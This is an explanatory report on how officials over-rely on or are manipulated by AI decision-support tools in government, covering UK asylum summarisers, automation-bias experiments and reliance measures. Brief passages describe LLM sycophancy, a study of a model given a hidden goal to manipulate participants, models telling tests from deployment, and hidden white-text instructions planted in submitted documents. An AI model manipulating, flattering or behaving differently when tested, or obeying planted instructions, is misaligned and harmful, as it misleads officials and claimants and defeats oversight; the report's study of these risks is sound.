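# Over-reliance and manipulation risks when AI decision-support tools are used in government

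## What decision-support tools do in government and how they can mislead officials

Public bodies use software to help officials decide, for example, who receives asylum, who gets bail and which benefit claims to investigate. A decision-support tool is software that gives an official a score, ranking, summary or recommendation but leaves them to make the formal decision. A fully automated decision involves no official. For example, when a tax authority's computer issues a fixed penalty for a late return, nobody looks at the case unless the taxpayer objects.

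The distinction between supporting a decision and making it matters legally because European law restricts solely automated decisions and requires human oversight of some tools. The distinction is less clear in practice, since an official who accepts every output has the power to decide but adds nothing to the result. This can happen through over-reliance, which means following a tool's output when it is wrong and the official had the means to notice. It can also happen through manipulation, which means changing an official's judgement by methods that bypass or mislead their reasoning. The manipulation can come from the tool, its developer, the agency or an outsider.

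### Three families of tool

A risk score reduces a person's record to a number or a category. In parts of the United States, judges deciding bail or sentences see a score for how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The model is trained on past cases, so the score reflects how people with similar records behaved, and no one at the hearing can check whether this defendant will reoffend.

Matching and detection systems compare new data with a list or a pattern and raise an alert when they find a match. Police forces that use live facial recognition point a camera at a crowd, and software compares each face with a watchlist. When the similarity passes a set threshold, an officer receives an alert and decides whether to stop the person. The officer can check an alert in seconds by comparing the face with the watchlist photograph, but gets no alert when the system misses someone.

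The newest type of tool is an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These assistants summarise, research or draft. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has two for asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and its Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. To verify a summary fully, an official has to read the whole document it was meant to shorten.

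### From the tool to the signature

To produce an interview summary, a generative model takes the transcript and a prompt and writes a new document. Johari (2026), on the Refugee Law Initiative blog, contrasts this with search, which retrieves existing text, and argues that generated text is shaped by the model's training data, the framing of the prompt and the compression of testimony into schematic prose. The summary can omit a fact without leaving a visible gap, so a person checking it can miss the omission.

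In the 2024 pilots, specialists read every summary before any caseworker did and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Specialists stopped screening every summary when routine use began on 27 April 2026, the date given in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the responsible minister (Norris, 2026). *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports 45 failures among 203 checked summaries, or about 22%. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so the 22% and the 9% may rest on different standards.

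Caseworkers who receive the summary must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, as Norris told Parliament. But the tool is meant to save time, and pilot users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than the comparison group. Some of that saving may come from quicker orientation, since users described the summary as a refresher, and some may come from reading less. Time logs cannot separate the two. The pilot version also gave no references to the transcript, because its designers wanted to keep it technically simple. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search for its basis, and some told interviewers that this took up most of the time saved.

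Managers see a case only if it is among the finished interviews and decisions they sample. Under their quality framework, they check whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted. But they may not be able to tell from a decision letter whether a fact came from the transcript or the summary, and a fact that the summary left out may not appear in the letter at all. Managers also set the pace of work. In a July 2025 survey by the borders inspectorate, 83.73% of asylum decision-makers said that senior managers put quantity before quality, according to therandomarchivist's opinion blog post *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*. The same post reports that Home Office reviewers examined 47 decisions to grant asylum in August and September 2025 and judged 37 of them likely to be incorrect because they lacked sufficient evidence. The system was therefore already letting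 weak decisions through before the summariser entered routine use.

If the claimant appeals, a tribunal judge signs the next decision. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to outline and summarise the evidence. They may not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for the judgment. But they may ask it to compare a draft decision with summaries of the evidence and point out omissions. If the summaries lack a fact, the comparison will probably miss it too. The claimant is well placed to notice the missing fact and can correct the interview record, but never sees the Home Office's summary, according to Illingworth.

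The Home Office has responded to such concerns by telling WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). This clarifies who has the authority to decide, but not what the caseworker has read and noticed before deciding. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026), a philosophical preprint, makes the general point that a person can stay responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention, confidence and responsibility around them.

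### Following too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. The policy brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that this can happen even when other information contradicts the output. Over-reliance, by contrast, is something an official does in a particular case.

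Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, an official acts on a tool's wrong output. For example, a summary might give the wrong month for an arrest, and the caseworker disbelieves the claimant because the dates seem inconsistent. In an omission error, an official misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a summary leaves out a period of detention and the caseworker does not look for one. Omission errors are harder to catch afterwards because there is no false statement for a reviewer to find.

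Officials can also under-rely on a tool, which means rejecting an output that is right. A settled tendency to do this is called algorithm aversion. Experiments in business settings have found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing a similar mistake. A campaign that only urges officials to distrust their tools could therefore prevent some wrong decisions but cause others.

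Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it matches what the official already believes, including stereotypes. A caseworker who doubts claims from a certain country might accept the tool's summary when it is unfavourable and check the transcript only when it is favourable. An audit that counted these checks would look reassuring, even though they catch only errors in the claimant's favour.

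### Bainbridge and the flight simulator

Concern about relying on people to monitor automated systems predates modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined process plants where operators monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Citing vigilance experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not closely watch a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

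Bainbridge's deeper objection is that organisations install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot retrace its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The knowledge needed to judge also fades without use. Bainbridge suspected that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later recruits would never acquire.

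The half-hour limit matters less in an office, where a caseworker handles separate files instead of watching a steady dial. The checking problem still applies. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript and then the summary is in much the same position.

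Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, holding a target steady with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Across the flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and displayed instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for six others.

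| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved performance overall, but the last row shows that it also created errors that unaided students hardly ever made. The students thought the aid could be wrong and even underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both types.

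A follow-up in the same report tested some obvious remedies on 144 students. Adding a second person to monitor the display, telling students they must verify every prompt, and showing the word "Verify" on the screen all failed to reduce errors. Teaching students about commission and omission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. These results are discouraging for safeguards that rely on a second signature or a reminder.

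Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) recounts that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alert, then stated in a questionnaire that such an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People's reports of their own reliance are therefore weak evidence. The Home Office interviewed users about over-reliance on its summaries, and none of them felt that the summary had influenced their decisions.

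These experiments may not reflect government casework well, because students with a joystick had ten seconds to react to a gauge, while a caseworker can reopen a file. The unaided group also had no equivalent of the wrong prompts, so the 65% is a base rate, not a measured effect of automation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), still describes research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as limited.

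### Four sources of manipulation

So far the tool has been wrong by accident. It can also steer.

An AI decision-support tool may itself mislead officials. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-generated text can match human-written text at changing people's beliefs in experiments. Such persuasion can be manipulative when it uses a fluent argument for a false conclusion, but not when it relies on good reasons. LLMs also tend to fit their answers to what the user seems to want, a tendency called sycophancy, which can mislead users without anyone intending it. A caseworker who asks an LLM where an account contradicts itself may get a list of contradictions even if the account has none.

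The developer chooses the training data and the behaviour that training rewards. These choices influence every summary, as Johari's point about generated text implies. They become manipulation if the developer uses them to covertly steer officials' judgements, for example towards outcomes that please the buyer.

The agency can shape what caseworkers see more directly, because it configures the tool and may write the prompt. If the prompt asked for inconsistencies but not corroboration, the tool would produce a slanted document that looks neutral to the caseworker. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that nothing guarantees prompts will stay the same from case to case, though this does not prove that the Home Office has changed them. An older case shows how much configuration can matter. In 2020 the Home Office stopped using a visa-processing algorithm after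 the non-profit Foxglove brought a legal challenge that alleged discrimination by nationality. Whether such a system manipulates the officials who use it, or only treats applicants unfairly, depends on what those officials know about how it sorts people.

Outsiders can plant content for the tool to read. An applicant or lobbyist might submit a document containing an instruction in white type on a white page, which a person would not see but an LLM might follow. They might also plant material on websites that an AI research assistant will later cite. The Home Office's policy search is less exposed to planted content than an assistant with access to the open web, because it draws on the department's own country notes.

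The same missing paragraph can result from error or manipulation. It is an unintentional error if the model dropped an account of torture while shortening a transcript, but manipulation if someone wrote the prompt to remove such accounts and let caseworkers believe the summary was complete. In either case, caseworkers over-rely on the summary if they had the transcript available and decided without opening it. Officials who have no access to the underlying material cannot over-rely in this sense, and the fault then lies with whoever designed the process.

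Over-reliance and manipulation can each make the other worse. A slanted summary does the most damage in an office where few people check the tool's output, so over-reliance makes manipulation easier. A tool that agrees with its users also gives them less reason to check, which increases over-reliance.

### Laboratory, office and routine use

Evidence about a tool comes from three stages, the first of which is laboratory testing. Researchers know the right answer, plant errors and compare people with and without the tool. This can establish cause, which is why the flight-simulator result has lasted, but the participants are often students whose decisions don't affect anyone's liberty. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, so tests of a model alone may also miss how it behaves later.

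When an office adopts a tool, real staff use it on real files, which can show how much time it saves, which features people use and what they complain about. The OECD's *Behavioural science* describes how a Cabinet Office toolkit for spotting hidden risks in everyday AI use identified biased messaging and staff who felt replaced in a case involving 6,000 British government workers. Pilots are poor at detecting over-reliance, though, unless someone plants errors. The Home Office removed the faulty summaries it found before caseworkers saw them, which was right for the claimants but meant that its pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have caught the faults. Its user survey was also small, and the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were six people out of 26.

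Routine use by a state body shows what the earlier stages leave out: backlogs, targets, tired staff, and errors that reach the person concerned. But there is seldom a comparison group, and the correct decision may be unknown or disputed. Outsiders also depend on what the agency discloses or what an inspector, court or campaigner obtains from it. In October 2026 Bot Mutiny reported that the borders inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its inspection topics for 2027. The inspectorate had found the year before that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the asylum tools "varied".

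## How over-reliance and manipulation are measured

In most experiments on over-reliance, participants read a case and answer, see the tool's advice, then answer again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and they used it to study advice between people before they applied it to software. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice only when it is right, and 20 of them used this design.

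*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and had to pick out the features it highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

Researchers collect the first answer because agreement with the tool doesn't prove reliance on it. An official who grants a claim on the tool's recommendation may have followed the tool or may have reached the same view unaided. In yes-or-no tasks, researchers learn much only when the advice contradicts the first answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reports that none of ten students in a preliminary study changed an answer that the advice confirmed, so the main experiment gave advice only when it contradicted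 the participant.

Officials often see a score or summary before they have formed a view of the case. Two-step experiments instead ask participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice. This may make them think harder, or make them reluctant to change their minds, so these experiments may understate how much officials over-rely on advice in their jobs. Researchers can also show the advice from the start and compare the results with those of a separate group that has no tool, as Skitka did with her flight simulator. This is closer to office conditions, but researchers cannot tell which participants changed their minds.

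### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a benefits official estimates that a claimant was overpaid by £40. The tool's estimate is £80, and the official settles on £70. The official has moved £30 of the £40 gap between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

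The measure works well for comparing reactions to identical advice. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and then showed everyone the same estimate, 163 pounds. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people. The quality of the advice therefore cannot explain the difference.

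But the formula does not include the correct answer, so it cannot show whether following the advice was right. The official in the example should have moved further if the true overpayment was £80 and not at all if it was £40, but the weight is 0.75 in both cases. In the photograph experiment, the person actually weighed 164 pounds, so participants who relied heavily on the advice did well.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. An official who starts at £79, sees advice of £80 and ends at £75 has a weight of −4, and a few such cases can distort an average. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes gaps of less than five units and limits the remaining weights to between 0 and 1.

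Different habits can also produce the same average weight. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half ignore it and half adopt it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. They found that people usually compromised between their own answer and the advice, but in some studies they ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

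### Following right and wrong advice

To find out whether people follow advice appropriately, researchers need cases with known answers. They can then calculate two rates:

- **Over-reliance rate:** the share of wrong advice that people accept.
- **Under-reliance rate:** the share of right advice that people reject.

Studies need to measure both how often people accept correct advice and how often they override wrong advice, because an official could eliminate over-reliance by rejecting everything. A score that combines the two rates can also hide which one improved. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice increased appropriate reliance, a combined score, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the explanations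 did not help them catch errors.

These rates don't account for the person's first answer. If an official wrongly decides to refuse a claim and the tool then wrongly recommends refusal, accepting that advice counts as over-reliance even though the tool didn't change the decision. Some researchers therefore use two narrower measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts with a wrong answer switches to the right one when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts with the right answer keeps it when the advice is wrong. An official who starts with the right answer in 50 cases where the tool is wrong, and keeps it in 20 of them, has a relative self-reliance of 40%.

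The narrower measures better show how the tool affected someone's judgement, but the simple over-reliance rate is more useful for judging a safeguard, because a reviewer is supposed to catch the tool's errors whatever they first thought. Neither shows whether the official could have noticed an error, so the researcher has to include the evidence that exposes it in the case file.

### Comparing the pair with each alone

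Agencies also need to know whether an official with a tool decides better than either would alone. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, for example, an official working alone might get 85% right and the tool 90%. If the official using the tool accepts all of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice, 93% of the decisions will be right, because the official corrects 30 of the tool's 100 errors.

The tool gives correct advice in 900 cases, and the official accepts all of it. In the other 100 cases the tool is wrong, and the official accepts its advice in 70 and rejects it in 30. Each case has only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. Together they get 900 + 30 = 930 cases right, more than either would alone, even though the over-reliance rate is 70%.

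Now suppose that 100 of these cases concern a group of people for whom the tool is right only 70% of the time, perhaps because its training data contained few of them. The official alone would still get 85 of these cases right. With the same habit, the official accepts the 70 right recommendations and 21 of the 30 wrong ones and corrects the other 9, so the pair gets 79 right.

| Right decisions | All 1,000 cases | Group of 100 |
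|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 850 | 85 |
| Tool alone | 900 | 70 |
| Official with tool | 930 | 79 |

The tool improves decisions overall but makes them worse for this group, and an evaluation that reported only the total would miss the harm. The general formula for two-option cases is:

pair accuracy = tool accuracy × (1 − under-reliance rate) + (1 − tool accuracy) × (1 − over-reliance rate)

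An official with this habit does worse with the tool than alone whenever the tool's accuracy is below about 79%. Under the formula, very different habits can also produce the same total. An official who rejected 4% of right advice and accepted 34% of wrong advice would also get 930 cases right, with less than half the over-reliance rate.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a single index for this comparison. They subtract the better performer's solo score from the pair's score, then divide the result by that solo score. In the example, the index is about +3% for all cases and −7% for the group. They have tested their framework only in a computer simulation, but the comparison requires only three accuracy figures.

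### Why override rates mislead

An agency can easily count how often officials depart from a tool's recommendations, but that rate alone does not establish whether they are rubber-stamping the recommendations or exercising independent judgement.

If a tool is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override only the 3% of recommendations that are wrong. The official in the worked example also overrode 3%, or 30 of 1,000 recommendations, but missed 70 errors. A third reviewer who overrode 3% of the 97%-accurate tool's recommendations at random would reject about 29 right recommendations and one wrong one out of 1,000. That would leave about 942 right decisions, fewer than the 970 the tool would have made alone.

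A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. If a tool is right 97% of the time and officials override 20% of its recommendations, they reject at least 17 correct recommendations out of every 100 it makes. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of two common laboratory measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

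An agency can interpret an override rate when it knows the tool's accuracy. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and officials override only 3%, they are accepting errors in at least 7% of cases. To estimate accuracy during routine use, an agency could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the tool's output or the original decision. The sample must include cases where the official accepted the recommendation, because that is where over-reliance occurs. In areas such as asylum, where experts can reasonably disagree, the agency would also need to know how often two experts differ without a tool.

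### Testing whether a tool changes minds

To measure manipulation, researchers need to know what people would have believed or chosen without it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, investment or health supplement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with an LLM that had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction, while a control group read one-sided information cards. Everyone then rated their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

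The researchers compared the groups with odds ratios. If 40 of 100 people changed sides after talking to the model, the odds would be 40 to 60. If 25 of 100 did so after reading the cards, the odds would be 25 to 75. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The cards were also one-sided, so the ratio measures the conversation's effect relative to that of slanted reading, and more persuasive cards lower it. The cards on health were unusually effective, which may partly explain why the model seemed weaker on that subject.

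Since not all persuasion is manipulative, Akbulut and colleagues call this result "persuasive efficacy" and separately measure how often the model attempts manipulation. They calculate the share of its responses that contain at least one of eight techniques, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. The researchers checked another LLM's labels against human ones, then used that LLM to label the responses.

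Researchers measured how often a model attempted manipulation under two sets of instructions. Both gave the model the same hidden goal, but one told it to use manipulative techniques and the other told it not to deceive. Manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of responses under the first set and 8.8% under the second, yet the two versions often changed people's minds at similar rates. Counting attempts is therefore a poor way to judge how much influence a model has, but measuring only influence would miss failed attempts.

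These participants were members of the public forming their own opinions. Officials apply rules to a case file they can check, which may make them harder to sway. A closer test would randomly assign officials either a balanced or a slanted summary of the same case, let them consult the full file, and compare their decisions.

### Paired prompts

Sycophancy needs a different test because a sycophantic model leans toward the user's view, which varies from user to user. Researchers can give a model two prompts that are identical except for the user's stated view. For example, in an asylum case, both prompts would contain the same transcript and ask whether the account is consistent. One would add "I think this account is credible" and the other "I don't think this account is credible". If the model's assessment changes to match, the stated view has influenced it.

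LLMs can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed answer proves little. Researchers have to run each version of the prompt many times and check whether answers differ more between the two versions than within each one. A third version with no stated view shows whether the model shifts towards the user's view in both directions or only in one, such as when the user is sceptical.

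The added view must not contain evidence, such as an official writing "the claimant gave me a different date last week", because that would be a good reason for the model's assessment to change. The test also cannot show which answer is right unless the researcher knows independently. Finding out whether an official would act on a flattering answer requires an experiment with people.

### What accuracy benchmarks leave out

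An accuracy benchmark measures the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. This gives the tool's accuracy in the formula above, but neither of the two reliance rates. Those rates depend partly on what the tool's errors look like, because people are less likely to notice a fluent mistake than an absurd one.

A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions if its errors are harder to spot. Suppose officials using either of two tools accept all correct advice and decide correctly whenever they reject wrong advice. The first tool is right 95% of the time, but its errors are so plausible that officials accept 80% of them, so 96% of final decisions are right. The second is right 92% of the time, but its errors are more obvious and officials accept only 20% of them, so 98.4% of final decisions are right. An agency that chose the tool with the higher benchmark score would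 make more wrong decisions.

Manipulation benchmarks without human participants have a similar gap. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view, and a simulated user may not react as a person would.

Experiments with people can fill these gaps, but most do not test officials. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined recruited lay people or online workers, whose tasks included identifying birds and judging hotel reviews. The over-reliance rates in these studies may not apply to trained staff working on real cases.

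### Measuring reliance on generated text

The measures above assume that a tool gives one piece of advice and a person accepts or rejects it. But a caseworker using an LLM might ask for a summary, question one paragraph, request a draft letter and rewrite half of it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that such exchanges have no clear moment of decision, and that the LLM's text may be only partly right.

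Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's text survives into the final document. Edit distance, for example, counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. On its own, this has the same problem as override rates, because a caseworker who leaves an accurate summary untouched has done nothing wrong. They also suggest planting errors in the text and recording whether users check its sources, which measures over-reliance more directly. If a researcher puts a false date into ten summaries and the date appears in six decisions, the official has missed six of the ten errors. For omissions, the researcher has to check whether the official found the missing fact.

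One proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome when there is no agreed right answer. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the model and failing to achieve the desired result. This standard is hard to apply in government, where the agency and the applicant may want different results and a sound decision can still turn out badly.

### Measuring the loss of unaided ability

None of these measures shows deskilling, which is when officials lose, or never acquire, the ability to do the work without the tool. Di Santi and Florida propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off and dividing the change in their score by the time between tests. An official who got 85% of test cases right in one year and 81% two years later would be losing two percentage points a year.

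The test cases would need to be equally difficult each time, and a comparison group without the tool would help rule out other causes, such as a change in the law or less training. New recruits who never learned a skill would show no decline in repeated tests, so the useful comparison is with recruits who learned the work without the tool. An agency can make that comparison only if it keeps a group of recruits who work without the tool or tests its staff before introducing it.

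## Experiments on whether officials follow wrong advice

In the few experiments that have tested officials, most participants rejected a recommendation when it conflicted with evidence on the same screen. These results are more reassuring than those from Skitka's flight simulator experiment. But the tasks were short and the conflicts were easy to see, and in the largest set of experiments there is no way to tell whether participants were right to reject the advice.

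### A school board and its algorithm

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that used the same task. Participants acted as board members of a secondary school that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The two conflicted by design, since the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation and sometimes had the best.

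About half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. The researchers told both groups that the scores had proved 95% accurate, then counted how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. The first two experiments used ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards without a professional qualification. The third used civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other public bodies.

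| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that participants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. Citizens treated the two sources about equally, while civil servants were clearly more reluctant to follow the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no general automation bias. They estimated that they could detect a difference of about five percentage points with the two citizen samples combined, so they may have missed a smaller one.

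Their conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because they defined automation bias as deferring to an algorithm more than to a human expert. People who deferred far too much to both would not have counted as biased. That didn't happen here, since around nine in ten participants overruled the score whatever its source. But the task has no correct answer, and if the scores really were 95% accurate, many of the people who overruled them were rejecting good advice. The experiments therefore show how people weigh a score against a written opinion, but they don't measure how often people follow a wrong score.

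The layout also made the conflict easy to notice, because both pieces of information appeared side by side in a table of three teachers. A caseworker who receives a misleading summary may have to find the contrary evidence on page 38 of a transcript, without any prompt to look for it.

### The same score under a different name

The March 2020 experiment also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname. For others, she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed her when she had the Dutch surname and 12.3% when she had the Moroccan one.

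The evidence for this difference is weak. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 on a two-sided test). When the researchers excluded people who had misread the task, the difference narrowed (7% against 9.5%) and was no longer significant.

Most of the gap also came from people who thought consultants had produced the scores. In that group, the dismissal rate rose from 6.2% for the Dutch name to 12.9% for the Moroccan one, while in the algorithm group it rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted a larger gap in the algorithm group, because people might feel freer to act on a prejudice when using an apparently neutral algorithm. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.147), but the experiment gives little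 support to the idea that algorithms make selective adherence worse.

Earlier American experiments were consistent with the headline result. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave members of the public details of people who had been arrested and asked them to predict who would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary, participants followed the score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. A score with no racial bias can therefore still widen a racial gap, because people follow it selectively. Green and Chen compared the score only with no advice, so participants might have treated a human expert's rating the same way. Their 2021 paper on government decisions examined whether risk scores change how people decide.

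Contrary to what the stereotype would predict, the Dutch civil servants dismissed the low-scoring teacher more often when her name was Dutch (8.3% of cases) than when it was Moroccan (5.0%).

### Did a scandal make officials wary?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think recent events explain the civil servants' behaviour. The survey went out weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had wrongly accused families of fraud with the help of an algorithm that used nationality to select people for checks. When asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of the civil servants named this case.

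The researchers could partly test their explanation that the scandal had put officials off algorithms. If it was right, officials who didn't know that public bodies used algorithms should have followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants. Among the 498 participants who didn't know, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference small enough to be chance. The overall figures imply rates of roughly 4% and 9% among everyone else, assuming that each group was split evenly between the two versions. The reluctance to follow the algorithm was therefore mostly among the participants most likely to have heard about the scandal.

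That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Officials who knew that public bodies use algorithms may not have known about the scandal, and those who follow such things may already have been more sceptical. The gap among the uninformed officials was in the same direction, and that group was too small to rule out a real effect. No one had given civil servants the task before the scandal, so there is no earlier result to compare.

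The explanation is even weaker for the results on the teacher's name, because the researchers report no similar test. They accept that officials may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially since a panel linked to the government had invited them. Civil servants also saw only the version of the task in which the low-scoring teacher had the best written evaluation, which made the score easier to reject. This might explain why they followed scores less often than citizens did, but not why they trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants.

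If the scandal did make officials more careful, an agency can't count on the effect lasting. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc say they cannot tell how long it would last.

### Aircraft, cadets and the public

Over-reliance is easier to see in a task with right answers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The countries were the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants saw ten images for seven or ten seconds each and gave an answer for each one. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right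 and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. These rates include switches to both right and wrong answers, so the group that switched most often may not be the one most likely to follow wrong advice.

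Armed forces now use AI tools to help select targets in war, so it matters more how soldiers respond to them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its discussion of the results gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures, but the ratio is similar in both.

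The researchers then looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the analysed rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that, when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. These estimates are closest to the over-reliance rate defined in the previous section.

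Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably exaggerate their aversion to algorithms. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as rejecting correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

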